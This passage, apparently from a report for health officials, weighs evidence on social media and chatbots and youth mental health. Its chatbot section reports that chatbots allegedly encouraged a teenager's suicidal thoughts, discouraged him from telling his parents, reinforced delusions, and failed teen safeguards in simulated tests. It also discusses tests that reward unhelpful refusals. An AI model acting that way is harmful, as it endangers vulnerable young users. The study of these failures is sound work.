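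Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), led by the paediatrician Jason Nagata, tried to separate the effect of social media use on depression from the effect of depression on social media use. They followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) reports that average use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day over that time, while depressive symptoms rose 35%. The two increases alone are very weak evidence that one caused the other, since many things increase as children get older.

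The stronger evidence came from comparing each child with his or her own average. Depressive symptoms tended to be higher in the year after a child used social media more than usual, but a rise in symptoms did not precede a rise in use. Such comparisons remove the influence of anything that stays fixed, such as a child's genes or a permanently difficult home, but not of things that change. For example, losing his friends in the spring could lead a boy to spend the summer online and also cause him to be depressed by the next survey.

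The same study also compared children with one another and found no association between average use and depressive symptoms after accounting for family circumstances. A warning based on it could reasonably tell parents to take note when a child's use increases, but the study doesn't support telling them that a child who has always used social media a lot is worse off than one who uses it less.

Nagata's team then examined the same American cohort at older ages, from about 12 to 16, and got a different result. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* that in the middle teenage years, especially among girls, problematic use and depressive symptoms each tended to predict a later rise in the other. The team found no such cycle for anxiety. The analysis covered 11,279 adolescents and five annual surveys.

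The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because the second study measured signs of addiction, such as failed attempts to cut back and irritability when offline. An adolescent can use social media for hours without these signs, and average scores stayed near 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. One of the six questionnaire items was about using social media to lift a bad mood. Depressed teenagers have more bad moods to lift, so this item may account for part of the association. In the study's favour, parents reported the depression and adolescents reported their own use, so a gloomy teenager could not inflate both answers.

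Officials should also not count these papers as two independent confirmations, because they share a cohort and a lead researcher. Anything peculiar to those families or questionnaires would affect both papers.

*Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?* (Pedro, 2026) describes a Swedish study in which Martina Zetterqvist and colleagues asked more than 3,000 15-year-olds about their time on social media and measured their mental health five years later. Time spent did not independently predict later anxiety or depression.

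This fits the wider research. Teague's team found that the association between social media and depression was strongest in studies that followed up within a year (0.12) and close to zero after more than three years (0.03), although the comparison relied on few studies. This may be because any harm fades, or because a 15-year-old's hours of use are a poor guide to the same person's hours at 17 or 19. The Swedish result is a good reason not to warn of lasting damage from heavy use at 15, but it does not rule out a year of poor mental health at 16, which parents would also want to prevent.

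Taken together, the longitudinal studies make it unlikely that the association arises only because unhappy teenagers use social media more. But they are consistent with a wide range of estimates of how much social media use itself contributes to poor mental health.

### From an odds ratio to a number of teenagers

Researchers often report the change in odds for each extra hour of use, and officials who want to quote such a figure have to put it in terms parents can understand. Kristina Venzhega's *Соцсети ухудшили показатели психического здоровья подростков* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports a typical finding, in which each additional daily hour on social media was associated with 15% higher odds of moderate or severe depressive symptoms and 12% to 13% higher odds of anxiety.

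If the odds ratio is 1.13 per hour and a teenager would have a 10% risk of depression with no social media use, we can calculate the risk at five hours a day in three steps.

1. Multiply 1.13 by itself for each hour. Five hours give 1.13⁵, or about 1.84.
2. Convert the 10% risk into odds, which are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.84 gives 0.205.
3. Convert back into a risk by dividing 0.205 by 1.205. The answer is about 17%.

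Five hours a day would thus mean 7 extra cases for every 100 such teenagers. But "84% higher odds" and "7 more in 100" both depend on assumptions that the odds ratio can't establish. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk at five hours a day | Extra cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 17.0% | 7.0 |
| Confounding explains half the association, leaving 1.063 per hour | 13.1% | 3.1 |
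| Confounding explains all of it | 10.0% | 0 |
| Only the fourth and fifth hours add any risk | 12.4% | 2.4 |
| The starting risk is 2%, as for a more severe illness | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| The odds ratio is 1.15 per hour | 18.3% | 8.3 |

The most important assumption is that the association is causal, because without it there are no extra cases to count. It is also the one that a more precise odds ratio would not support. A survey of a million teenagers could estimate the odds ratio at 1.130 and still leave the second and third rows of the table as plausible as before.

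The assumption of a steady increase is also doubtful. In the London study, the odds ratios for more severe depressive symptoms were 1.21 for about half an hour to an hour a day, 1.12 for one to two hours and 1.47 for more than three. Only the last was clearly distinguishable from no difference. If other teenagers resemble those pupils, a "per hour" figure overstates the danger of the first hour or two and misleads worried parents of light users, to whom it does not apply.

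The starting risk is the easiest of these to find out, and officials should never quote a ratio without it.

### What such evidence can justify in a warning

Based on this evidence, an official could truthfully say that teenagers who spend more than about three hours a day on social media are more likely to have symptoms of depression, that the heavy use came before the symptoms in several studies, and that researchers don't know how much of the difference it causes. The statement should include how many teenagers out of 100 have symptoms in each group. It could add that signs of lost control, such as repeated failure to cut back, deserve attention separately from hours of use.

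This evidence is enough to support advice that would do little harm if the association turned out not to be causal. Advice about sleep is the best candidate. Shen's team estimated that too little sleep and trouble falling asleep could account for between 11% and 33% of the associations they found, and a teenager who leaves the phone outside the bedroom will probably benefit whether or not social media harms mental health. The same evidence supports a ban much less strongly, and a ban would also take away any good social media does for teenagers who have few friends nearby.

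Associations alone do not justify saying that social media causes poor mental health, or promising that a given number of cases would disappear if teenagers stopped using it. They also can't establish a safe daily limit. The three-hour figure recurs in these studies largely because researchers used it as a boundary between answer categories, and no one has found that the danger begins there. An official who wants to make any of these claims needs studies in which something other than the teenagers' own choices changed how much social media they used.

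## Judging experiments and natural experiments on social media

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to cut down on social media or carry on as usual. Lonely or depressed people are then about equally likely to end up in either group, so confounding is unlikely to explain a later difference in mood between the groups. When researchers can't assign people, they sometimes find a natural experiment, in which an event outside their control, such as a product's staggered launch, gives some people access before others.

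Experiments and natural experiments support claims about cause much better than associations do. But they depend on their own assumptions, and nearly all participants in the trials have been adults.

### How the trials work

In a typical trial, researchers recruit a few hundred students or other young adults and ask half of them to give up or limit social media for one to four weeks. Everyone fills in mood questionnaires before and after, and the difference between the two groups at the end is the estimated effect.

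People in a social media experiment know whether they have given up an app, whereas a dummy pill can keep patients in a drug trial from knowing which treatment they received. In The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), another reprint from the New York Times, Odgers says that people who constantly hear that social media is bad for them will naturally report feeling better after a break.

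That article was about *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025), in which 295 volunteers aged 18 to 24 cut their social media use for a week and their depressive symptoms fell by 24.8%. The break was optional, and the researchers did not assign anyone to carry on as usual. Ferguson told the New York Times that without such a comparison the numbers were "literally meaningless". People who feel unusually bad when a study begins tend to feel better a week later whatever they do. The volunteers with the worst depression improved most, which this tendency alone would produce.

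In a 2023 advisory, the U.S. Surgeon General reported that students with high levels of depression improved their depression scores by more than 35% when they limited social media to 30 minutes a day. According to an endnote, their average score on a depression questionnaire fell from 23 to 14.5. Although the figure comes from a randomised trial, it only compares the same students before and after the limit. To estimate the limit's effect, officials would have to subtract any improvement among depressed students who had no limit.

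Melissa Hunt and her colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran that trial in 2018. Andrea Howard, a psychologist at Carleton University, and her student co-authors have since tried to repeat it four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. Their first three studies included 644 iPhone users under 30, some of whom had to limit their social media use, usually to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Those with a limit felt no better than the rest.

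But hardly anyone kept to the limit. The participants had been using social media for nearly three hours a day, and only 10% of those with a limit stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. A fourth study, of 229 people, raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. Only two people kept to it every day, and the two groups' use did not differ significantly.

Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, points out that Howard's team, unlike Hunt's, registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. But his title goes too far. Howard's team tested the effect of asking young adults to cut down, and most of them didn't. The result is useful to an official drafting advice, because a warning also asks people to cut down, and does so without daily reminders. But it provides little evidence about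 what would happen if they succeeded.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) largely solved the problem of compliance by paying American adults to deactivate either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They used Meta's records to see who logged back in. The trials began with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The control groups also deactivated, but only for the first week, so that everyone felt part of the same kind of study.

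People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which did not meet the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the many political outcomes they also tested. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111). This fits the common worry about young women, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and the differences between the age and sex groups could be due to chance.

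Records of phone use, available for more than a quarter of the participants, help explain why the effects were so small. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. Those who left Instagram replaced all of their Instagram time with other apps. The trials therefore compared Facebook and Instagram mainly with TikTok, YouTube and other apps. Giving up all social media might have a larger effect.

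The samples were unusual too. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and everyone had to agree to stay off the platform for $25 a week. Some authors worked for Meta, although the academic authors were unpaid and had the final say on the analysis and text.

Two of the lead authors had published a smaller Facebook trial in 2020. In the 2023 advisory, the U.S. Surgeon General said four weeks off Facebook in that trial had improved well-being by about 25% to 40% as much as psychological interventions such as therapy. In the larger trial, the figure was about 22%, based on an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations for such interventions.

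Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data with the usual correlational methods, as if there had been no experiment. The results differed from the experimental estimates in unpredictable directions. This is a strong reason to prefer even a flawed trial to a large survey.

### Why reviewers of the same trials disagree

Because most trials are small, reviewers combine them. Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average improvement of *d* = 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that less time on social media would improve teenagers' mental health. But the data are compatible with both no benefit and a benefit of almost 0.2, which many health officials would want.

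Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed Ferguson's data. They removed seven studies in which nobody had cut down on social media and separated short breaks from long ones. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (*d* = −0.175), while longer ones made them feel better (*d* = 0.156). Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, attribute this to withdrawal, in which people feel irritability and cravings in the first days and benefit later. They also cite a reanalysis that kept only measures of depression, anxiety and similar symptoms and found an effect of 0.22.

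Withdrawal is a plausible explanation, but studies were not randomly assigned to be long or short, and the longer ones may also have recruited different people or asked different questions. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 articles and found no consistent pattern by length. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026, however, found that longer breaks helped more with depression. Yet the six-week deactivation trials, which were longer than any previous trial of complete abstention, produced some of the smallest effects.

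The two newer meta-analyses found similar overall results. Burnell and colleagues covered 5,544 people and found an average improvement in well-being of *g* = 0.17 (interval 0.08 to 0.27). The participants were all students or other adults, with an average age of 23, and 70% were female. The preprint covered 35 studies and 7,160 people and reported 0.22 for depression (0.12 to 0.32) and 0.19 for anxiety (0.05 to 0.34). The reviewers found no evidence of harm, though results for several outcomes varied widely between studies.

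The results of these analyses differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Burnell's team said its estimate gave "only weak support" for restricting use. Haidt and Rausch, citing what appears to be the same analysis, report "consistent improvements" and give separate figures for depression (0.19) and anxiety (0.28). Ferguson counts it among three meta-analyses with null or weak results. The third, a review of 10 studies in *Scientific Reports*, found no effect.

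Officials should not count these reviews as separate confirmations, because they draw on many of the same trials. Neither of the two newer reviews can have included the deactivation trials by Allcott and colleagues. Those trials were completed by 31,282 people, several times more than either review's total. The small trials may exaggerate the benefit, perhaps because researchers are less likely to publish a small trial that finds nothing. But some, such as Hunt's, restricted several platforms at once, which could produce a larger real effect.

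### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta ran its own trial, known internally as Project Mercury, with the measurement company Nielsen. According to court documents that Haidt and Rausch describe, Meta asked a random group of users to leave Facebook for a week. Meta wrote in its summary that people who stopped using Facebook reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. It then called off further work and dismissed the results as "tainted" by the existing media narrative about the company. The documents emerged in November 2025, in a lawsuit brought by American school districts.

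The results point in the same direction as most of the published trials, and they are more credible because Meta had no wish to find harm. But the quoted summary doesn't give the size of the effect or the number of participants. It also describes "people who stopped", who may have been only the most willing of those Meta asked. Meta's objection that participants knew what they were supposed to feel is self-serving, but Odgers and Ferguson make the same objection to other trials.

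Officials who want to cite Project Mercury should first ask Meta for the protocol, the questionnaire and the results for everyone it assigned to a group. If Meta refuses, officials can fairly report that it withheld evidence, but they still won't know how much harm that evidence shows.

### How a small effect can matter

Suppose 15% of the teenagers in a city score above a questionnaire's cut-off for probable depression. If scores follow a bell curve, the cut-off is 1.04 standard deviations above the average. Now suppose every teenager's score improves by 0.2 standard deviations. The cut-off is then 1.24 standard deviations above the new average, and about 11% of teenagers score above it. In a city with 10,000 teenagers, the number above the cut-off would fall from 1,500 to about 1,080.

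It is fair to call this effect both small and important. A teenager who began at the 50th percentile would move only to the 58th percentile of the original scores and might not notice, but 420 fewer teenagers would be above the cut-off. The table applies the same calculation to the published estimates, again starting from 15%.

| Source of the estimate | Improvement in standard deviations | Share left above the cut-off |
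|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram | 0.041 | 14.1% |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | 0.060 | 13.6% |
| Ferguson's meta-analysis | 0.088 | 13.0% |
| Thrul and colleagues, breaks of a week or more | 0.156 | 11.7% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 0.17 | 11.4% |
| June 2026 preprint, depression | 0.22 | 10.4% |

Haidt and Rausch make a similar calculation with an effect of 0.22 on a well-being scale. They estimate that if young adults cut down on social media for two weeks, the prevalence of clinical depression would fall by about a third. On their figures for the scale, this is a fall from about 7.7% to 5.0%, or fewer than 3 people in 100. The preprint also estimates that a short worldwide reduction in use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms.

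The arithmetic is sound, but short trials in adults may not supply the right number to use in it. Teenagers might respond more or less strongly than 23-year-old volunteers. An improvement that partly reflects participants' expectations could disappear outside a trial, and one measured after two weeks might not last until the summer. Many people would also ignore the advice, as Howard's participants did.

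The calculation also assumes that everyone improves by the same amount. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, John Torous, who co-wrote the one-week detox study, said responses varied enormously and not everyone benefited. If all the benefit went to people who were already well, the average would improve but nobody would cross the cut-off. People who do cross it may have moved only from just above it to just below it, which is not the same as recovering from an illness.

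Officials could therefore use such a calculation to show why a small average effect deserves attention, but they should not publish the result as a forecast of how many cases a warning would prevent.

### What individual trials can miss

A person who quits Instagram for an experiment still lives among people who use it. Her friends may make weekend plans there without her, so the break could make her lonelier than if everyone had quit together. Haidt and Rausch describe a study in which college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most others on campus would quit too, students would, on average, have paid for it to happen. The study measured preferences rather than depression, but it shows that students saw quitting together differently from quitting alone.

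*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general criticism of trials that assign individuals. It describes an experiment in which Facebook let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Measuring only the people who saw the message would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

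Their other objection is that removing a cause may not undo its effect. If long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, stopped for a week, they would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Years of social media use could similarly leave habits or an illness that a month's break does not reverse. A short break can even make something harmful look beneficial. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, although quitting is good for them.

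These are good reasons not to treat a weak trial result as proof that social media is safe, but they don't show that the true effect is larger. Bak-Coleman's team acknowledges that feedback within a network can dampen or reverse an effect as well as amplify it. The paper's clearest examples are voting and political division, which depend on groups more obviously than one person's depression does. A study of what happens when a whole community gains or loses access would provide better evidence.

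### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges over the next two and a half years before it admitted the general public. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this staggered launch as a natural experiment. They combined launch dates at 775 colleges with nearly 360,000 responses to a national survey of students' health that ran before, during and after the expansion.

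Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 20% to 24% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 18% to 19% at one that is still waiting for it. The increases are 4 points and 1 point, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the difference, 3 points. Permanent differences between the colleges cancel out, as does anything that affects all students equally, such as a national recession.

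The launch raised scores on the researchers' index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The survey did not include a standard depression questionnaire, so they gave the survey's questions and a standard questionnaire to more than 500 other students and used the answers to convert the result. They estimated that the shares of students with depression and with an anxiety disorder each rose by about 2 percentage points, from 25% and 16% respectively. These are the 9% and 12% increases "over baseline" in the 2023 advisory. Parents would have found "about 2 more students in every 100" clearer.

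The estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined, and so avoids one of Bak-Coleman's main objections. It is also close to the result of an individual trial. The launch raised a measure of severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations, while leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial improved a depression measure by 0.09. Braghieri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the similarity because the studies differ in many ways. Still, the comparison gives no sign of a large network effect that the trial missed.

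The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same number of points at every group of colleges. This could easily be wrong. Suppose something unrelated to Facebook increased depression by a tenth everywhere. A college that started at 30% would rise by 3 points, and one that started at 20% would rise by 2. If the first college had just received Facebook, the method would wrongly attribute the extra point to Facebook.

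Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, argues that the study is vulnerable to this error. Facebook went first to Harvard and other elite universities and much later to many community colleges. The researchers sorted colleges into four groups by launch date. Students in the earliest group already had worse mental health than those in the last, and the difference was about as large as the estimated effect of Facebook. When the researchers left out either of these groups, the result was no longer statistically significant. Without the earliest group, the estimate fell to 0.059, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.14.

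Braghieri and his co-authors replied that leaving out the earliest group could make the average effect look too small, because its students were more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longer. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and received research funding from Meta, answered that the greater vulnerability is also a reason to doubt that these students' mental health would have followed the same path as everyone else's. He also agreed that 0.059 is not clearly different from the original 0.085.

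The researchers' best defence is a separate comparison of students who answered the same survey at the same college but had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. This comparison doesn't assume that different colleges would otherwise have followed the same path, and it suggests that the harm grew with exposure. The researchers also found no sign that the groups of colleges were diverging before the launch. The study is fairly good evidence that early Facebook harmed some students, though the size of the effect is much less certain than the two precise percentages suggest.

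### From college students to 300,000 cases and younger teenagers

The 2023 advisory also said that, across the whole US college population, the launch "may have contributed to more than 300,000 new cases of depression". The U.S. Surgeon General attributed this to one of the study's authors, citing a news article by the broadcaster NPR. The figure seems to have been calculated as 2% of 15 million students.

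This treats an uncertain average as if it applied to every college in the country. The confidence interval around 0.085 runs from about 0.02 to 0.15. If cases rise in proportion to the index, the 300,000 could be anywhere from about 70,000 to 530,000, even setting aside Eckles's objection. The colleges had also volunteered for the survey, and on average only 37% of the students they approached responded. The "cases" are students whose answers suggest they would have scored above a questionnaire's cut-off. The launch had no statistically clear effect on actual diagnoses of depression among students overall, although diagnoses rose among the most vulnerable students.

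The advisory then argued that if such "sizable effects" occurred in college students, they raised serious concerns about children and adolescents, who are at a more vulnerable stage of brain development. This is a reasonable cause for concern, but using the result to estimate effects on younger teenagers would require evidence that they respond at least as strongly and use the product in a similar way. Braghieri and colleagues wrote that their estimates apply to college students and that researchers should test other groups.

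The study's evidence on how the harm arose is another reason for care in applying its results to younger teenagers. It suggests that students were harmed by comparing their social lives unfavorably with other students'. The effects were strongest among those likely to feel left out, such as students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. A 13-year-old who lives with her parents may be more sensitive to such comparisons, or may make fewer of them.

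The product has changed as well. Facebook in 2004 had profiles and friend lists but no news feed or general photo sharing. Today's platforms could be more harmful, or harmful in other ways, but a study of the early site can't show whether they are.

An official could have written that Facebook's arrival at colleges probably worsened some students' mental health, perhaps adding about 2 cases of probable depression per 100 students, and that nobody had run a comparable study of younger teenagers. This statement would have supported the same call for caution without the figure of 300,000.

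### Broadband and mental health

Other natural experiments use the spread of high-speed internet, which reached some places years before others. Haidt and Rausch, who describe themselves as making the case for the prosecution, summarise four such studies. Where broadband arrived, young people's mental health got worse by several measures:

- people's own reports of their mental health in Germany
- hospital diagnoses of mental disorders in Italy
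- diagnoses among adolescents, especially girls, in Spain
- suicide rates in the United States

A study from England found that the effects on adolescents' well-being were strongest among heavy users. Another examined suicidal behaviour among American teenagers from 2009 to 2019.

Several of these studies include adolescents, and some use medical records, which don't depend on how participants expect to feel. They therefore complement the trials well. But a broadband connection also brings games, pornography, online shopping and new jobs. To attribute harm to social media, researchers have to assume that these other changes had little effect on mental health.

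The one contrary study that Haidt and Rausch found shows that this assumption can fail. Broadband expansion in the United States from 2000 to 2008 was followed by better well-being and fewer suicides, which the study attributed mainly to lower unemployment and poverty. Those years came mostly before teenagers had social media on their phones, so the contrast with the later American study fits the idea that social media made broadband harmful. But the contrast also fits other explanations, because the economy and the rest of the internet changed between the two periods.

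The broadband studies therefore support a warning about young people's internet use more directly than one about Instagram or TikTok. They would better support the narrower warning if the harm appeared only where teenagers took up social media, or if it followed the launch of a particular platform.

### Learning from bans

A ban can take a whole group of friends off a platform at once, which no trial of scattered volunteers can do. Australia raised the minimum age for social media accounts to 16 in 2025. Other countries have passed similar rules, though Ferguson notes that French courts struck down France's. Haidt and Rausch argue that the evidence already justifies Australia's rule.

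Australia's age limit for social media applies to the whole country, so there are no unaffected Australian 14-year-olds to use as a comparison group. Researchers could compare Australians just below and just above the age limit, but these teenagers are often friends, and most of the older group used social media before the rule began. They could also compare Australia with similar countries, if mental health trends there were like Australia's before the rule began.

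In either case, they need to know how much time under-16s actually spend on social media. If most of them keep using it through false birthdays or older siblings' accounts, unchanged rates of depression would show that the rule failed to keep them off, as with the 30-minute limits in Howard's studies, not that social media is harmless. After only about a year, no evaluation can show whether children who start at 16 are healthier at 20.

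Phone bans that schools introduce at different times are closer to Facebook's staggered launch. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers have already used differences between schools' policies to study learning and mental health, but warn that schools don't adopt bans at random. A head teacher may introduce a ban because bullying is getting worse, or may hire a new counsellor at the same time.

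Haidt and Rausch say that school phone bans are beginning to produce educational benefits. Better concentration in class is a good reason for a ban, but it is not evidence about depression. A pupil who can't use a phone at school may spend longer on it in the evening, so evaluators should measure sleep and phone use over the whole day.

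## Assessing the evidence on chatbots and young people

Officials have started to issue warnings about chatbots, although reviewers have much less evidence to work with than the dozens of trials available on social media. In a report for the US Congress, Greene-Sanders (2026) notes that much of what researchers know about how people interact with chatbots comes from short-term studies and company disclosures.

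### The source behind the 2026 advisory's claim

In the 2026 advisory, the U.S. Surgeon General said that the rapid growth of companion AI "introduces new risks related to mental and physical well-being". The only reference for this sentence is a three-page article by Rita Rubin in the medical journal *JAMA*, "Millions Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support".

Rubin's article is journalism, quoted in a UC Irvine notice, *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). In the quoted passage, Stephen Schueller, a psychologist at Irvine, tells Rubin that companies have tried to follow the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval process and failed because it doesn't fit chatbots. An article like this can show that many people seek support from chatbots and that experts are worried, but not that companion chatbots harm children's mental health, let alone their physical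 health.

The article and the advisory's sentence also concern different products. People seek mental health support from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as from companion apps. The advisory's glossary defines "chatbot" but not "companion AI", so a parent can't tell whether the sentence covers a homework helper that a child also confides in. The office could have accurately written that millions of people seek emotional support from chatbots and that some experts fear harm, which would still have told parents something new.

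The American Psychological Association (APA) issued two health advisories on AI in 2025, one about adolescents and one about chatbots and wellness apps. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, cites the second in comments on medical device regulation. The APA advised people not to treat chatbots as a substitute for qualified care and asked companies to build in protections for young users. Nobody has shown that chatbots can adequately replace a therapist, which is enough to support both recommendations even without evidence that chatbots have already made teenagers' mental health worse.

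### A dangerous reply and a decline in mental health are separate claims

If an official says that a chatbot told a 14-year-old how to hide an eating disorder from her parents, a complete and authentic transcript can prove this product-failure claim. A claim that chatbots are making teenagers' mental health worse is a population claim. Proving it requires a comparison between how teenagers fare with chatbots and how they would fare without them, which transcripts cannot provide, however many there are.

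Whether a chatbot ever gives dangerous advice and whether it leaves teenagers worse off on average are separate questions. A chatbot might give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000 but comfort lonely teenagers in thousands of others, leaving teenagers better off on average. Another might never write an objectionable sentence and still leave teenagers worse off because they stay up until two in the morning talking to it.

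A product-failure claim is often enough to justify a warning. A safety regulator can tell parents that a toy's battery cover comes off without first showing that the toy has harmed public health. But the regulator has to name the toy, and a warning based on a transcript should likewise name the chatbot, the version and the date.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

Much of the transcript evidence comes from Common Sense Media, an American group that researches and campaigns on young people's use of technology. Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, describes four months of tests that the group ran with Stanford researchers on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The group's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still rates the risk of using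 them for mental health support "unacceptable".

In October 2026 the group published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, reported that most of the safeguards had failed and that the chatbot did not alert parents when users talked about self-harm or suicide. ABC News used "some" rather than "most" in its headline, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Before quoting either word, an official should find out how many safeguards the group tested, how many conversations it held for each, and how many of those went wrong.

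Testing more conversations gives a more precise estimate of how often a chatbot replies dangerously. If testers hold 50 conversations and get 10 dangerous replies, the failure rate is 20%, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. If they hold 300 and get none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 dangerous replies in a million similar conversations. Both rates apply only to conversations like the testers', so such tests can show that a hazard exists but can't measure the risk to real teenagers.

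*Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) finds that the artificial messages in many safety tests sound like adults rather than children. It also objects that many tests count a refusal as safe, when a teenager already reluctant to ask for help may take a refusal as a reason to stop asking.

Cha's team showed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners a set of invented messages from young people in trouble, each with two real chatbot replies. The practitioners judged whether each reply would leave the young person better or worse off. They thought some replies that looked appropriate could do harm, and broadly agreed that a chatbot should lead a young person towards human help. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot, and the practitioners saw only single replies, not long conversations. But the researchers' criticism of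 tests that reward refusal does not only favour chatbot companies, since such tests can pass harmful replies as well as fail helpful ones. Officials who commission tests could ask clinicians to grade whole conversations without knowing which company's chatbot produced them.

An official could truthfully write that, in the October tests, people posing as teenagers discussed self-harm with ChatGPT for Teens and the product did not alert parents. The official should add that the tests don't show how often this happens to real users.

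### Deaths, lawsuits and clinical cases

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) lists his mother, Megan Garcia, among the speakers at a research conference in October 2026. Deaths like his have done more than any study to draw officials' attention to chatbots, and dismissing them as anecdotes would be callous. But officials need to be clear about which facts in such a case are evidence.

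A teenager's use of a chatbot before his death is very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to it. A Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 64% of teenagers who die by suicide would have used them, assuming those teenagers are otherwise typical in their use. The content of the conversations is far more informative. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, or discourages him from telling his parents about them, proves a grave product failure, whatever else contributed to the death.

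It is harder to determine whether he would have lived without the chatbot. A court may have to decide that for one person, using the evidence the two sides present. Until then, a complaint contains one side's allegations, and a settlement can leave them untested. Lawsuits may be most useful to officials for the company records they make public, as happened with Meta's Project Mercury.

Psychiatrists have also described patients with what journalists call "AI psychosis", in which delusions appear or grow worse during long exchanges with a chatbot. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* says chatbots "may have caused" it in a small number of people. A good case report gives the order of events, including whether the patient had delusions before using the chatbot. The report is more persuasive if the delusions faded when the patient stopped using the chatbot and returned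 when the patient started again. Even then, treatment may explain the improvement, since patients often begin it when they stop using the chatbot, and someone in the early stages of psychosis may be unusually drawn to a companion that is always available. Case reports also can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out people who use chatbots for months and stay well.

News coverage can make such evidence sound stronger than it is. The headline of *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) states that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms, but the article's summary says only that extensive use "can be linked to" severe outcomes. A health office that copied the headline would present an association as a cause.

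### What 1,331 incidents can show

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest came from two other public databases.

The total includes serious incidents that did not involve a conversation with a chatbot, so it is not a count of children whom chatbots have harmed. One incident is Setzer's death, which did involve such a conversation. In another, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. In a third, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student.

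The number of incidents in the collection also depends on what journalists, regulators and lawyers choose to pursue, so a doubling next year could reflect more dangerous chatbots or greater press interest. The collection also leaves out children who used the same products without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

Two researchers classified each incident. On a sample of 150, their agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for what went wrong, where 1 is perfect agreement. Firm conclusions usually require 0.80, so Jiao's team treats its findings about what went wrong as provisional and makes no causal claims.

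The collection is more useful as a guide to what officials should test. Harm occurred more often alongside misuse, poor oversight or a badly chosen setting than alongside a defect in the model. On Setzer's case, the researchers point out that a long relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. A test that grades one reply at a time would not detect this kind of harm.

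### Surveys of how young people use chatbots

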